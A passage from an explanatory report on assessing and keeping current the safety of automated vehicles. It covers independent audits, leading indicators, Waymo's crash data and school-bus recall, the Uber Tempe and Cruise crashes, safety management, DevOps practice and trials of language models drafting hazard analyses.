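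**Independent assessors.** UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team make the detailed technical assessment. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Companies receive no special certificate for complying and don't have to announce that they comply.

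Waymo and Aurora have also brought in outside auditors. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had reviewed its safety case programme by reading policies and interviewing staff. The auditors confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice and an international standard for assurance cases. This is evidence that Waymo has a sound process and follows it, but not that the auditors independently judged the cars to be safe enough.

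Edge Case, a safety assessment company, spent three months in 2026 examining Aurora's case. It reviewed the structure of the whole case and chose for itself which claims to check in detail, so Aurora couldn't steer it towards the best evidence. But a sample can miss serious problems. If ten of 500 claims had poor evidence and the assessors checked 50 at random, they would miss all ten about a third of the time. Edge Case's announcement doesn't include the sample size.

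Aurora also hired Edge Case, whose board includes Aurora's chief executive. Edge Case says he doesn't help select projects or influence reports, but an assessor with no such connection would be more convincing. Neither audit announcement mentions any weaknesses the auditors found, although a case with hundreds of claims almost certainly has some. A regulator could choose the assessor and bill the developer, which would weaken the assessor's incentive to please the developer. It could also require the assessor to publish any findings the developer hasn't resolved.

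Waymo has published what it measures under its twelve criteria, but not what counts as a pass. Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets because they think industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. That is a reason not to impose Waymo's targets on other companies, but Waymo could still publish them. Without them, outsiders can't judge how demanding each criterion is.

Aurora publishes the top four levels of its framework, but Loba and colleagues point out that the public version contains no evidence for the claims. The company shared its safety case with federal and Texas agencies before its driverless launch, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. Confidential review lets officials examine evidence that contains trade secrets or would help an attacker, but the public has to trust that the officials have the time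 and expertise to find mistakes.

Developers could publish much more, including their claims, assumptions, thresholds and known limitations, while revealing little about how their code works. They could also publish a dated forecast for each major release, such as 0.8 injury crashes per million miles in a particular city. A year later, anyone could compare the forecast with the crash records.

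## How is the assessment kept current after release?

A company can check a forecast of 0.8 injury crashes per million miles once its cars are in service. If the forecast is right, the cars should have about eight such crashes in 10 million miles, and the chance of 15 or more is less than 2%. A company that has had 15 should therefore treat the forecast as wrong and find out why. To notice the mistake before that many crashes happen, it needs to measure things that change sooner than the injury rate.

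### Leading and lagging indicators

A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a measured quantity that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in operation. *Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries. *Leading* indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses and late braking.

The hospital shuttle's safety case failed when people started riding electric scooters on the shuttle's path. The table below adds invented indicators to that safety case.

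| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Type | When the team reviews the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the path moves faster than 2 m/s | People tracked above 2 m/s near the lane | Leading | At the first one |
| The shuttle stops for anyone about to cross | Stops less than a metre from a person, per 10,000 km | Leading | At seven |
| The shuttle is safe enough to run | Injuries | Lagging | At the first one |

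The first indicator would have exposed the scooter problem on the day the hire company arrived, before anyone turned across the lane.

Setting a trigger means balancing false alarms against missed changes. Suppose the team predicted two close stops in each 10,000 km period. A trigger of four would go off by chance in one period out of seven, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. A trigger of seven would go off by chance less than once in 200 periods, but if the true rate doubled, it would detect the change in only about one period out of nine. Adding up results over several periods helps but delays the warning.

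Leading indicators produce far more data than crashes do, but they are harder to interpret. *In use monitoring of AVs*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, recommends using both. It points out that nobody has yet established how leading indicators relate to risk for automated vehicles, and that nobody can until the vehicles are in service. Regulators and companies therefore need to start collecting the data early.

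In October 2026, the European Commission presented a UN working group with results on how well indicators of danger separate crashes from normal driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Commission tested the indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people driving their own cars. Each indicator's score is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on it than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. The gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed, scored 0.832.

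These scores are good, but a short gap is still not a reliable alarm. With a score of 0.883, a threshold could catch about 80% of crashes while wrongly flagging about 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one flag in 25,000 would be correct. The indicator is more useful for comparing software versions over many miles.

The result also doesn't show that cars which often follow closely will crash more later, because a gap always shrinks just before a rear-end crash. And it may not apply to automated cars, because the drivers were human. An automated car with a short gap may brake sooner than a person would, or may not have detected the vehicle ahead.

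### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are still the most direct test of a safety claim, and Waymo has enough miles to compare some of its crash rates with those of human drivers. In 2025, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%), or about 0.04 per million miles against 0.23.

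The interval is wide because it is based on very few events. The cars had roughly two serious crashes where human drivers would have had 13. There is more data on milder injuries. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, so the improvement extended to people outside the car. Waymo's later public data covers 127 million miles through September 2025 and shows about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

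One objection is that the researchers work for Waymo and chose the human benchmark. The insurer Swiss Re, also working with Waymo, compared liability claims, which don't depend on police records. It found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. The whole difference is therefore unlikely to come from how Waymo counts crashes, although an analysis without Waymo's involvement would be more convincing.

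Researchers usually raise the human injury rate to allow for crashes missing from police records. If they assume that 32% are missing, an 80% reduction relative to the corrected human rate would still be about 71% without the correction, so the correction alone can't account for the result.

The benchmark is a harder problem because it reflects all drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with the competent and careful driver in British and European rules. The cars have also driven too few miles to show whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate used in the mileage calculation, human drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles.

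The cars in these figures also ran many software versions, mostly on city streets, so the totals are weak evidence of how safe a new release is or how safely the cars drive on freeways. Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### What a change reopens

When a company changes its system or the way people use it, some of the old evidence stops applying. *Change impact analysis* is the work of finding out which. The IET recommends one for any modification or upgrade that could affect safety, in line with IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The analysis could go like this:

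1. Describe exactly what differs, including training data and code from other companies.
2. Follow the traceability links from the changed part to the requirements, hazards and claims that depend on it.
3. Find every other function that uses the changed part's output, and ask whether it relied on the old behaviour.
4. Sort the affected claims into those that still hold, those that fail and those that are now uncertain.
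5. Produce new evidence for the last two groups before releasing the change in stages.

The table gives typical results for a driverless car.

| Change | Hazards to reopen | Requirements to check | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software for predicting other road users | Any in which the car acts on what it expects others to do | Limits on prediction errors, rules for giving way | Every scenario that involves giving way |
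| A camera in a new position | Blind spots, glare and dirt | Detection distance for each kind of object | Track tests and fresh recordings, because old ones show the wrong view |
| A new city | Unfamiliar signs, vehicles, weather and customs | ODD limits and local traffic law | Scenarios for each local difference, then drives with an operator |
| A new use, such as freeway driving | Nearly all, because higher speed makes crashes worse | Braking distances and the fallback | Most of them, at the new speeds |

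Automated *regression tests* make frequent changes practical. They rerun old tests against the original pass criteria, as the IET suggests. They show whether the car can still do what engineers once checked, but a change that causes a new kind of mistake can pass all of them.

A new use can create a hazard, as freeway driving did for Waymo. On a city street, a car that fails to notice a lane closure can usually stop within a few metres. According to NHTSA, Waymo's 2026 recall concerned cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue "at speed". Waymo removed the hazard by restricting freeway driving until a software repair was ready.

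Waymo admitted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. All affected cars had these restrictions by 20 April 2026, about two weeks before Waymo filed the recall report.

Narrowing the ODD is often the best first response, because it takes effect in days and doesn't depend on new software working properly. But it only works if the car or its operators recognise the excluded conditions.

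### Connecting the safety case to live data

Updating a safety case by hand is slow. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies mostly do it manually, at high cost and with many errors, and that their impact analyses tend to reopen more of the safety case than necessary. They propose *continuous assurance*, in which software links each claim to the evidence and operating data that support it.

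Their framework attaches two kinds of monitor to the safety case. An assumption monitor checks a stated condition, such as the shuttle's 2 m/s limit, and reopens the claim when it detects a violation. A confidence monitor tracks a claim's confidence score, which might start at 0.98 and fall as unfavourable evidence arrives. If the score drops below a set threshold, such as 0.95, the claim needs review.

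When the system changes, the team collects the differences between versions, the monitor logs, the incident reports and the reopened claims. Software uses the links to sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim also has an estimate of how much work it would take to get new evidence, so the team can rerun easy checks automatically and save its experts for the difficult ones.

If the shuttle's operator fitted brakes that respond more slowly, the team would follow the links and find that it has to repeat the brake tests and recalculate how wide a strip the sensors need to monitor, but does not have to repeat the door tests.

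Abeywickrama and colleagues have demonstrated the framework on the nuclear inspection robot, but only the part that applies before release. Their software rebuilds part of the safety argument when certain mathematical checks change, but engineers still link other results by hand. The monitoring and the handling of later changes exist only as a design.

Even with better software, the framework can only monitor assumptions that somebody wrote down. If nobody had thought about the speed of people on the path, the shuttle's safety case would have raised no warning when scooters went by. A monitor that relies on the vehicle's own sensors also repeats their errors. A car that doesn't recognise a school bus's signals won't record that it ignored them, so the company needs some evidence from outside the car.

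### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Under American medical device law, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for devices with AI in December 2024.

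The first part of a plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a program finds signs of stroke in brain scans from two makes of scanner. The manufacturer's plan for adding a third make might require 500 new scans from at least three hospitals, detection of at least 92% of strokes, and no loss of accuracy on the original scanners. (These figures are invented.) If the new version detects only 90%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the program to find tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that is a different intended use.

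This approach sets the test before anyone knows the result, and lets the regulator influence updates without reviewing each one separately. But it suits narrow changes best. A plan for a driverless car might allow "more accurate prediction of other road users", subject to tests of accuracy and collisions. An update could pass those tests and still make the car respond wrongly to a kind of vehicle the tests left out, which is close to what happened at Waymo in 2025.

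### The school bus case

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. In Texas, drivers who face these signals must stop and stay stopped.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. This is Waymo's own explanation, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

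The first public report of the fault came from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped at a side street on 22 September, then drove round the front of a bus and down its left side while students were getting off. News coverage prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's first known case of the fault also dates from 22 September and was picked up by its own monitoring.

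Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. A committee approved an urgent repair on 30 October, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The repair took eight weeks from the first known case. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, based on NHTSA's figure of about two million miles a week.

Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that its software updates were in place. On 20 November, schools in Austin told the company that its cars had illegally passed five more school buses since that letter. The schools were counting an average of 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Waymo was still installing the repair for most of those two weeks, so some of the five cars may have had the old software.

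The school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company announced a voluntary recall in early December and said it believed the repair was sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

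That same month, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US board that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and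 the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The recall repair could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this incident. It stopped the car from making it a priority to clear the way for the bus, but in this case the car waited and then acted on a wrong answer. A recall addresses a particular defect, so other causes can still expose children to the same hazard.

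On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into the software fix, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was installed. Waymo responded that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

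Having most incidents come after the repair is less damning than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between the repair and the query. If the incidents were spread over that whole time, the weekly rate could have fallen by almost three-quarters after the repair, and most incidents would still have come after it.

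Waymo's statement suggests a different pattern. If the incidents stopped by the beginning of March, those after the repair happened within only about 12 school weeks. They could be the majority only if the weekly rate stayed above three-quarters of its earlier level. In that case, the November repair would have achieved fairly little at first, and later changes would account for most of the improvement. Both calculations ignore the growth of the fleet, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

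### What is known and what isn't

Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and some did so after the company had finished its repair. In one case, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations documented by the Austin district and six recorded by schools in Atlanta. In one of the Austin violations, a car drove on while a student was crossing. Nothing in the federal accounts suggests that a child was injured in these incidents.

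The total is unknown because NHTSA has kept Waymo's figures confidential. Investigators have not yet explained the incidents that happened after the repair. There may have been more than one fault from the start, because Waymo describes cars that slowed or stopped and then moved off too early, while the Austin transport director said some didn't stop at all.

It is also unclear how the cars compare with human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 are about 0.7% of those. Koopman's estimate would be right if Waymo's cars made up 0.07% of the traffic that met stopped buses, but if they made up 0.7%, they would be no worse than everyone else. Waymo could settle this by publishing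 how many stopped buses its cars encountered.

Koopman also asks whether the behaviour was old, in which case Waymo should have noticed it sooner, or new. Waymo's recall report supports the second answer, which means that more than 100 million miles of driving with earlier software did not reveal the problem with the August release.

The table suggests where each failure could have come to light. It relies partly on Waymo's explanation and might change when the investigators finish.

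| Failure | Stage that could have caught it | How |
|---|---|---|
| New predictions made stopped cars drive on | Change | Trace every function that uses the predictions, then test each one around school buses |
| The fault lasted eight weeks | Operation | Track how often cars move before the stop arm retracts, and withdraw the release when the rate rises |
| Violations continued after the repair | Testing | Require enough clean encounters with real buses before calling the problem solved |
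| A wrong answer sent a car past a bus | Design | Analyse the assistant's "No" as an unsafe command, and require a second opinion before the car moves |
| The cars kept driving at school times | Release | Agree in advance which violations will suspend or restrict the service |

The third row requires more testing than a team could do in an afternoon in a car park. Suppose the repaired cars still passed one in 200 stopped buses. A team that staged 60 encounters would have about a three in four chance of seeing no violations. It would need about 600 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 200.

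Waymo had a reasonable argument against stopping its service, because some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who have more crashes and also pass school buses. But it could have put safety drivers in the cars or avoided school buses by using the online apps that track them, as Koopman suggests. When the problem was floods or freeway closures, Waymo restricted its cars until it had a lasting repair. It could have restricted them here too until it had shown that the November repair worked.

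The case also shows how much incident reports depend on observation. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because buses there carry cameras, while in Atlanta someone had to witness a car's behavior. A city with neither cameras nor a witness might have had the same problem but no reports of it.

### When the whole fleet fails at once

In the school bus case, each car made its mistake separately, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected many cars at once. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions across the city and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

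Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

Testing one car would not have revealed the problem, because a single car that reaches a dark junction stops, requests help, gets an answer within a minute and drives on. The danger comes from what the cars share, as it did when two sensors depended on one washer pump.

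In an invented example, 800 cars share 20 assistants, who each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. Normally each car asks for help about once an hour, so the assistants have capacity to spare. In a power cut, each car needs an answer after every 12 minutes of driving. The assistants can't keep up, and the fleet settles at about 240 cars moving and 560 waiting, each for nearly half an hour. Doubling the staff would still leave 320 cars waiting. The queue would largely disappear if each car asked less than once every 40 minutes, so making the cars less dependent on the assistants is more effective.

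Waymo's response was partly along these lines. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out, and would improve its emergency procedures.

A team can look for such failures by applying its guide words to the fleet as well as the car. It can ask what would happen if every car lost its data connection, received the same faulty map or stopped within the same ten minutes. It then needs requirements for the service as a whole, such as a limit on how many cars may block junctions at once and a point at which the company stops accepting passengers. It can test these requirements by flooding the remote assistance centre with simulated requests. The European Commission proposed in October 2026 that the UN's rules for automated driving require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, GlobalAutoRegs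 reports. For a power cut, such a plan would have to include moving hundreds of stationary cars on jammed roads.

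## How can risk assessment be built into everyday product development?

A recovery plan for stranded cars only works if someone is responsible for starting it. People also have to keep the hazard list current, check suppliers' changes and stop releases that aren't ready. A *safety management system* (SMS) sets out who does this work and how. SMSs are well established in aviation, where they have four parts: a safety policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the protective measures work) and promotion (training and communication).

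The table applies the main elements to the hospital shuttle from the earlier sections.

| Element | What it means for the shuttle | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Managers agree in writing that no launch date overrides a serious open hazard | No date has ever moved |
| Named responsibilities | One engineer answers for each hazard | Someone who has left still owns six of them |
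| Authority to stop a release | The safety manager can block an update alone | Blocking it needs the consent of whoever promised the launch |
| Hazard log | Each entry gives causes, protective measures, evidence and unfinished work | Entries change only before an audit |
| Training | Attendants practise taking over and evacuating passengers | Staff sign to say they have read the manual |
| Supplier control | The brake supplier must announce changes before delivery | The team learns of new brake software from a fault |
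| Internal reporting | Anyone can raise a concern and gets an answer | Nobody has raised one for months |
| Audit | Someone outside the team checks samples of the work | The auditor checks only that documents exist |

Waymo described some of these elements in 2020. One programme deals with safety problems before new software reaches public roads or the company's test site. After release, another collects concerns from employees, riders, suppliers and the public, and the Safety Board settles the most serious ones. These channels help but don't guarantee a quick response, as the five-week wait for approval of the school-bus repair showed.

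### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

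When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber's engineers had added to prevent braking for false alarms. At 43 mph, the car travels 19 metres in one second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, the factory system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

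That left the operator, who was looking at a phone. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Its cameras recorded operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

Each of these choices had a practical reason, and a team reviewing them one at a time might have accepted them all. A hazard log would have listed them under the same hazard, "the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian", and shown that every remaining protection depended on one person staying alert for hours. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan and no safety manager responsible for making that connection.

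The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2018 that a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed the company's executives five days before the crash to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and that some operators lacked proper training. Miller had no power to stop the cars himself.

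### Cruise after the dragging crash

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The earlier sections described what its software got wrong. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company dealt with the authorities afterwards, and published the findings in January 2024.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Staff planned to play the full video rather than describe the dragging, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise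 admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise also kept its driverless cars on the road until California suspended its permits on 24 October, so for three weeks the fleet ran with a known and dangerous response to hitting someone. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. The circumstances were rare, which was an argument for keeping the cars running, but Cruise could have set every car to stay where it was after any contact with a person until engineers had a fix.

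Uber lacked basic parts of a safety management system. At Cruise, the information was widely known, but it didn't lead anyone to restrict the fleet or give regulators a full account. A company can reduce the risk of a similar failure by deciding in advance who takes charge after a serious crash, which events automatically suspend the service, and who must check that reports to the authorities are complete.

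### The V-model and its limits

Safety work also has to fit the way engineers build the product. Carmakers traditionally use the *V-model*, in which a team designs from the whole product down to its smallest parts, then tests from the parts back up to the whole. Each design level has a matching test level. The levels below follow Nouri's description, and the shuttle is an invented example.

| Level | Safety requirement on the way down | Test on the way up |
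|---|---|---|
| Concept | The shuttle must not hit people crossing its lane | Trials on the real path |
| Function | It stops within 2.5 seconds of someone entering the watched strip | Track tests of the whole shuttle |
| System | Sensors and computer react within 0.5 seconds, and brakes stop the shuttle in another 2 | Tests of the sensors, computer and brakes together |
| Software | The tracking program reports a new object within 0.2 seconds | Automatic tests on recordings |

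The pairing makes engineers think about how to test a requirement while they are writing it. It also helps them locate faults. If the tracking program passes its own tests but the shuttle stops too late, they can look for the fault in the levels above.

The V-model works less well for parts that learn from data. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proposes repeating the V, using data from simulation and real use in each pass. The proposal draws partly on Tesla, whose engineers wrote more than 200 triggers that detect likely mistakes by the car's neural networks and save the data for retraining. New versions first run in *shadow mode*, processing live sensor data without controlling the car. Ullrich and colleagues point out that Tesla hasn't explained how it decides that a version is safe enough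 to leave shadow mode. Their own model leaves the safety argument to its users, and they only sketch how it would apply to automated driving.

### One code change from proposal to release

Many software teams work in much shorter cycles, an approach called *DevOps* because development and operations form one continuous loop. A team may release an update every week, so it has to examine the hazards of each change as it goes along.

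Suppose the shuttle keeps braking for blowing leaves, and standing passengers sometimes stumble. A programmer proposes that the software wait 0.3 seconds to confirm an object before braking, a shorter version of Uber's wait. (All the figures here are invented.)

When the programmer submits the change, an automatic impact check traces everything that depends on the altered code and flags the claim that the shuttle stops for anyone about to cross.

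A safety engineer then opens the affected entries in the hazard log. The change makes it less likely that sudden braking will throw passengers off balance, but more likely that the shuttle will hit someone. The wait increases the shuttle's stopping time from 2.5 to 2.8 seconds. A person walking at 2 m/s covers 5.6 metres in 2.8 seconds, but the sensors monitor only 5 metres on each side of the lane.

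Automatic tests replay 2,000 recorded crossings. The emergency stops now exceed the 2.5-second limit, so the system rejects the change. The programmer widens the watched strip to 6 metres and asks for a new limit of 2.8 seconds. Programmers shouldn't be able to change such a limit themselves, because they could then get any failing change through by loosening the test. The safety engineer approves the new limit once the sensors have passed fresh tests at 6 metres.

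During the human review, a colleague asks what happens if the software labels an object a leaf, then a person, then a leaf again. Every new label restarts the wait, but the tests had all passed because none of the recordings contained such a case. The programmer makes the software count the wait from the first detection, and the team adds the case to its automatic tests.

The team then updates the safety case with the new stopping time, the wider strip and the sensor results. Software like that of Abeywickrama and colleagues can do part of this work, but a person still has to judge whether the argument holds.

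Finally, the safety manager releases the update to one of ten shuttles for two weeks, with an attendant on board. The team will withdraw the update if the shuttle twice stops less than a metre from a person. At the old rate of two such stops per 10,000 km, the chance of two in the trial's 1,400 km is only about 3%. The trial will probably catch a large deterioration but is too short to detect a small one.

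### What the Chalmers researchers found

In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) reviewed 62 studies and grouped the difficulties of combining safety work with rapid releases into 11 challenges. One is that safety specialists often work apart from programmers, which leads to misunderstandings and late releases. Some teams therefore include a member with safety training, while an independent assessor stays outside the team.

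Keeping the safety case up to date is another challenge. One of the reviewed studies reports that updating it for a single bug fix can take up to two weeks. If a team released a fix every week and completed one two-week update at a time, it would be 26 updates behind after a year. It would have to release fixes less often, combine its updates or release software whose safety case described an older version.

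Dividing the safety case into modules can shorten this work. Each component gets its own argument and a precise statement of what it needs from other components and what it guarantees them. If a change leaves that statement true, the team doesn't have to reopen the argument for the whole vehicle. Limiting the rework is harder when a change affects both safety and cybersecurity, and Nouri found no published method for tracing the effects of a change from one to the other.

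The researchers also found that the design phase had received too little attention. Automated simulation has made testing much faster, but there were few methods for quickly updating hazard analyses and requirements. Nouri (2026) notes in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* that most companies' public safety reports also concentrate on simulation and road tests, and cites only one that covers requirements and one that covers safety analysis.

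This suggests that a hurried team will fall behind on hazard analysis. It doesn't prove that developers skip it, because a public report is a poor guide to what a company does internally. In the shuttle example, the automatic tests take minutes, but the safety engineer has to work out which hazards the change affects. If the team skips that step, its tests will cover only the dangers it has already thought of.

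### Hazard analysis drafted by language models

The Chalmers group tried to speed up this step with language models. In the first trial, *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), a single request for a complete hazard analysis gave poor results. The output improved when the researchers split the work into smaller tasks with separate instructions, but they still considered expert review crucial.

In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2024), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues tested a fuller version built on GPT-4. They first compared the model's results on two functions without giving it any instructions for the analysis. It produced sensible hazards for automatic emergency braking, which has plenty of public documentation, but not for a newer function that steers around obstacles. A good result on a familiar system may therefore reflect the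 model's training data, and a company would need the help most with an unfamiliar system.

With detailed instructions, the model drafted an analysis of the steering function in less than a day, far faster than a team of experts usually would. Nine safety experts from three companies then reviewed it without knowing that a language model had written it. According to Nouri, the draft met most of the quality criteria on average, but some requirements were irrelevant or badly worded. The model also misinterpreted specialist terms and couldn't reliably read diagrams. The experts found the tool useful but insisted that people review everything it produces. The drafting time excludes that review, so it doesn't show how much time a company would save overall.

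Wu and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on their industrial cases of unintended acceleration. The models were good at naming who was at risk but much worse at assigning the integrity level. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each level equal weight, the best model scored 0.261. A few simple rules based on speed, road type and who was nearby scored 0.171, which was better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

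The most dangerous mistake is to rate a hazard that needs an integrity level as needing only ordinary quality management. The models did this for 14.9% of the hazards that needed a level, or about 30 in every 200. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41%. The models also overrated some hazards. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. Engineers thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and assigned ASIL B, while a model rated the situation uncontrollable, which gave ASIL D.

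Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them. Their results show more clearly that models are poor at rating hazards than that they are good at exploring them. Even the best model's descriptions of the hazardous event averaged about 1.8 out of 5 for agreement with the engineers' versions, because models left out details such as slopes and distances. The marking may have been too strict, since in one example the engineers' version mentions a downhill road that isn't in the scenario printed in the paper. Newer models may also do better.

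Using several models for hazard analysis doesn't remove the need for review. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that models from different companies broadly agree on the substance of the hazards but differ in how many they list. The models were trained on much of the same material, so they may also miss the same hazards. The study also applied its hazard-analysis tool to itself. The resulting list of dangers includes invented or misapplied safety standards, results that vary between runs without the user knowing, and unchecked analyses that appear to have passed.

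Engineers can sensibly use these tools by writing their own list first and then comparing it with the model's. They still get a second opinion, and a fluent draft is less likely to limit what they think of. They should assign the ratings themselves. Nouri, who also interviewed 29 people from car companies, suppliers and consultancies, would have people write the safety arguments for now, because writing them is the last chance to notice missing evidence. He also expects that models will take under an hour to write some code that would take a team several days. Faster programming means more changes to analyse, so the hazard analysis could fall further behind even if models speed it up.

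### Delay, paperwork and pressure

Safety reviews can delay good changes as well as bad ones. If a repair would prevent one injury a week, a two-week review leads to two more injuries on average, unless the company restricts the service in the meantime. Urgent repairs therefore need a faster review, with the right reviewers on call and a full analysis soon afterwards. Nouri and colleagues cite AutoX, a robotaxi company that said its simulation and hardware tests let it update software within two days. This example shows how fast testing can be, but not whether anyone had time to think about new hazards.

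Teams can also complete safety paperwork without thinking carefully about the risks. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it handed over the work. Anyone who read the hazard log carefully could have seen that the analysis was unfinished, but a count of completed documents would not have shown this. That is a good reason for auditors to pick a few serious hazards and follow each one through to the evidence.

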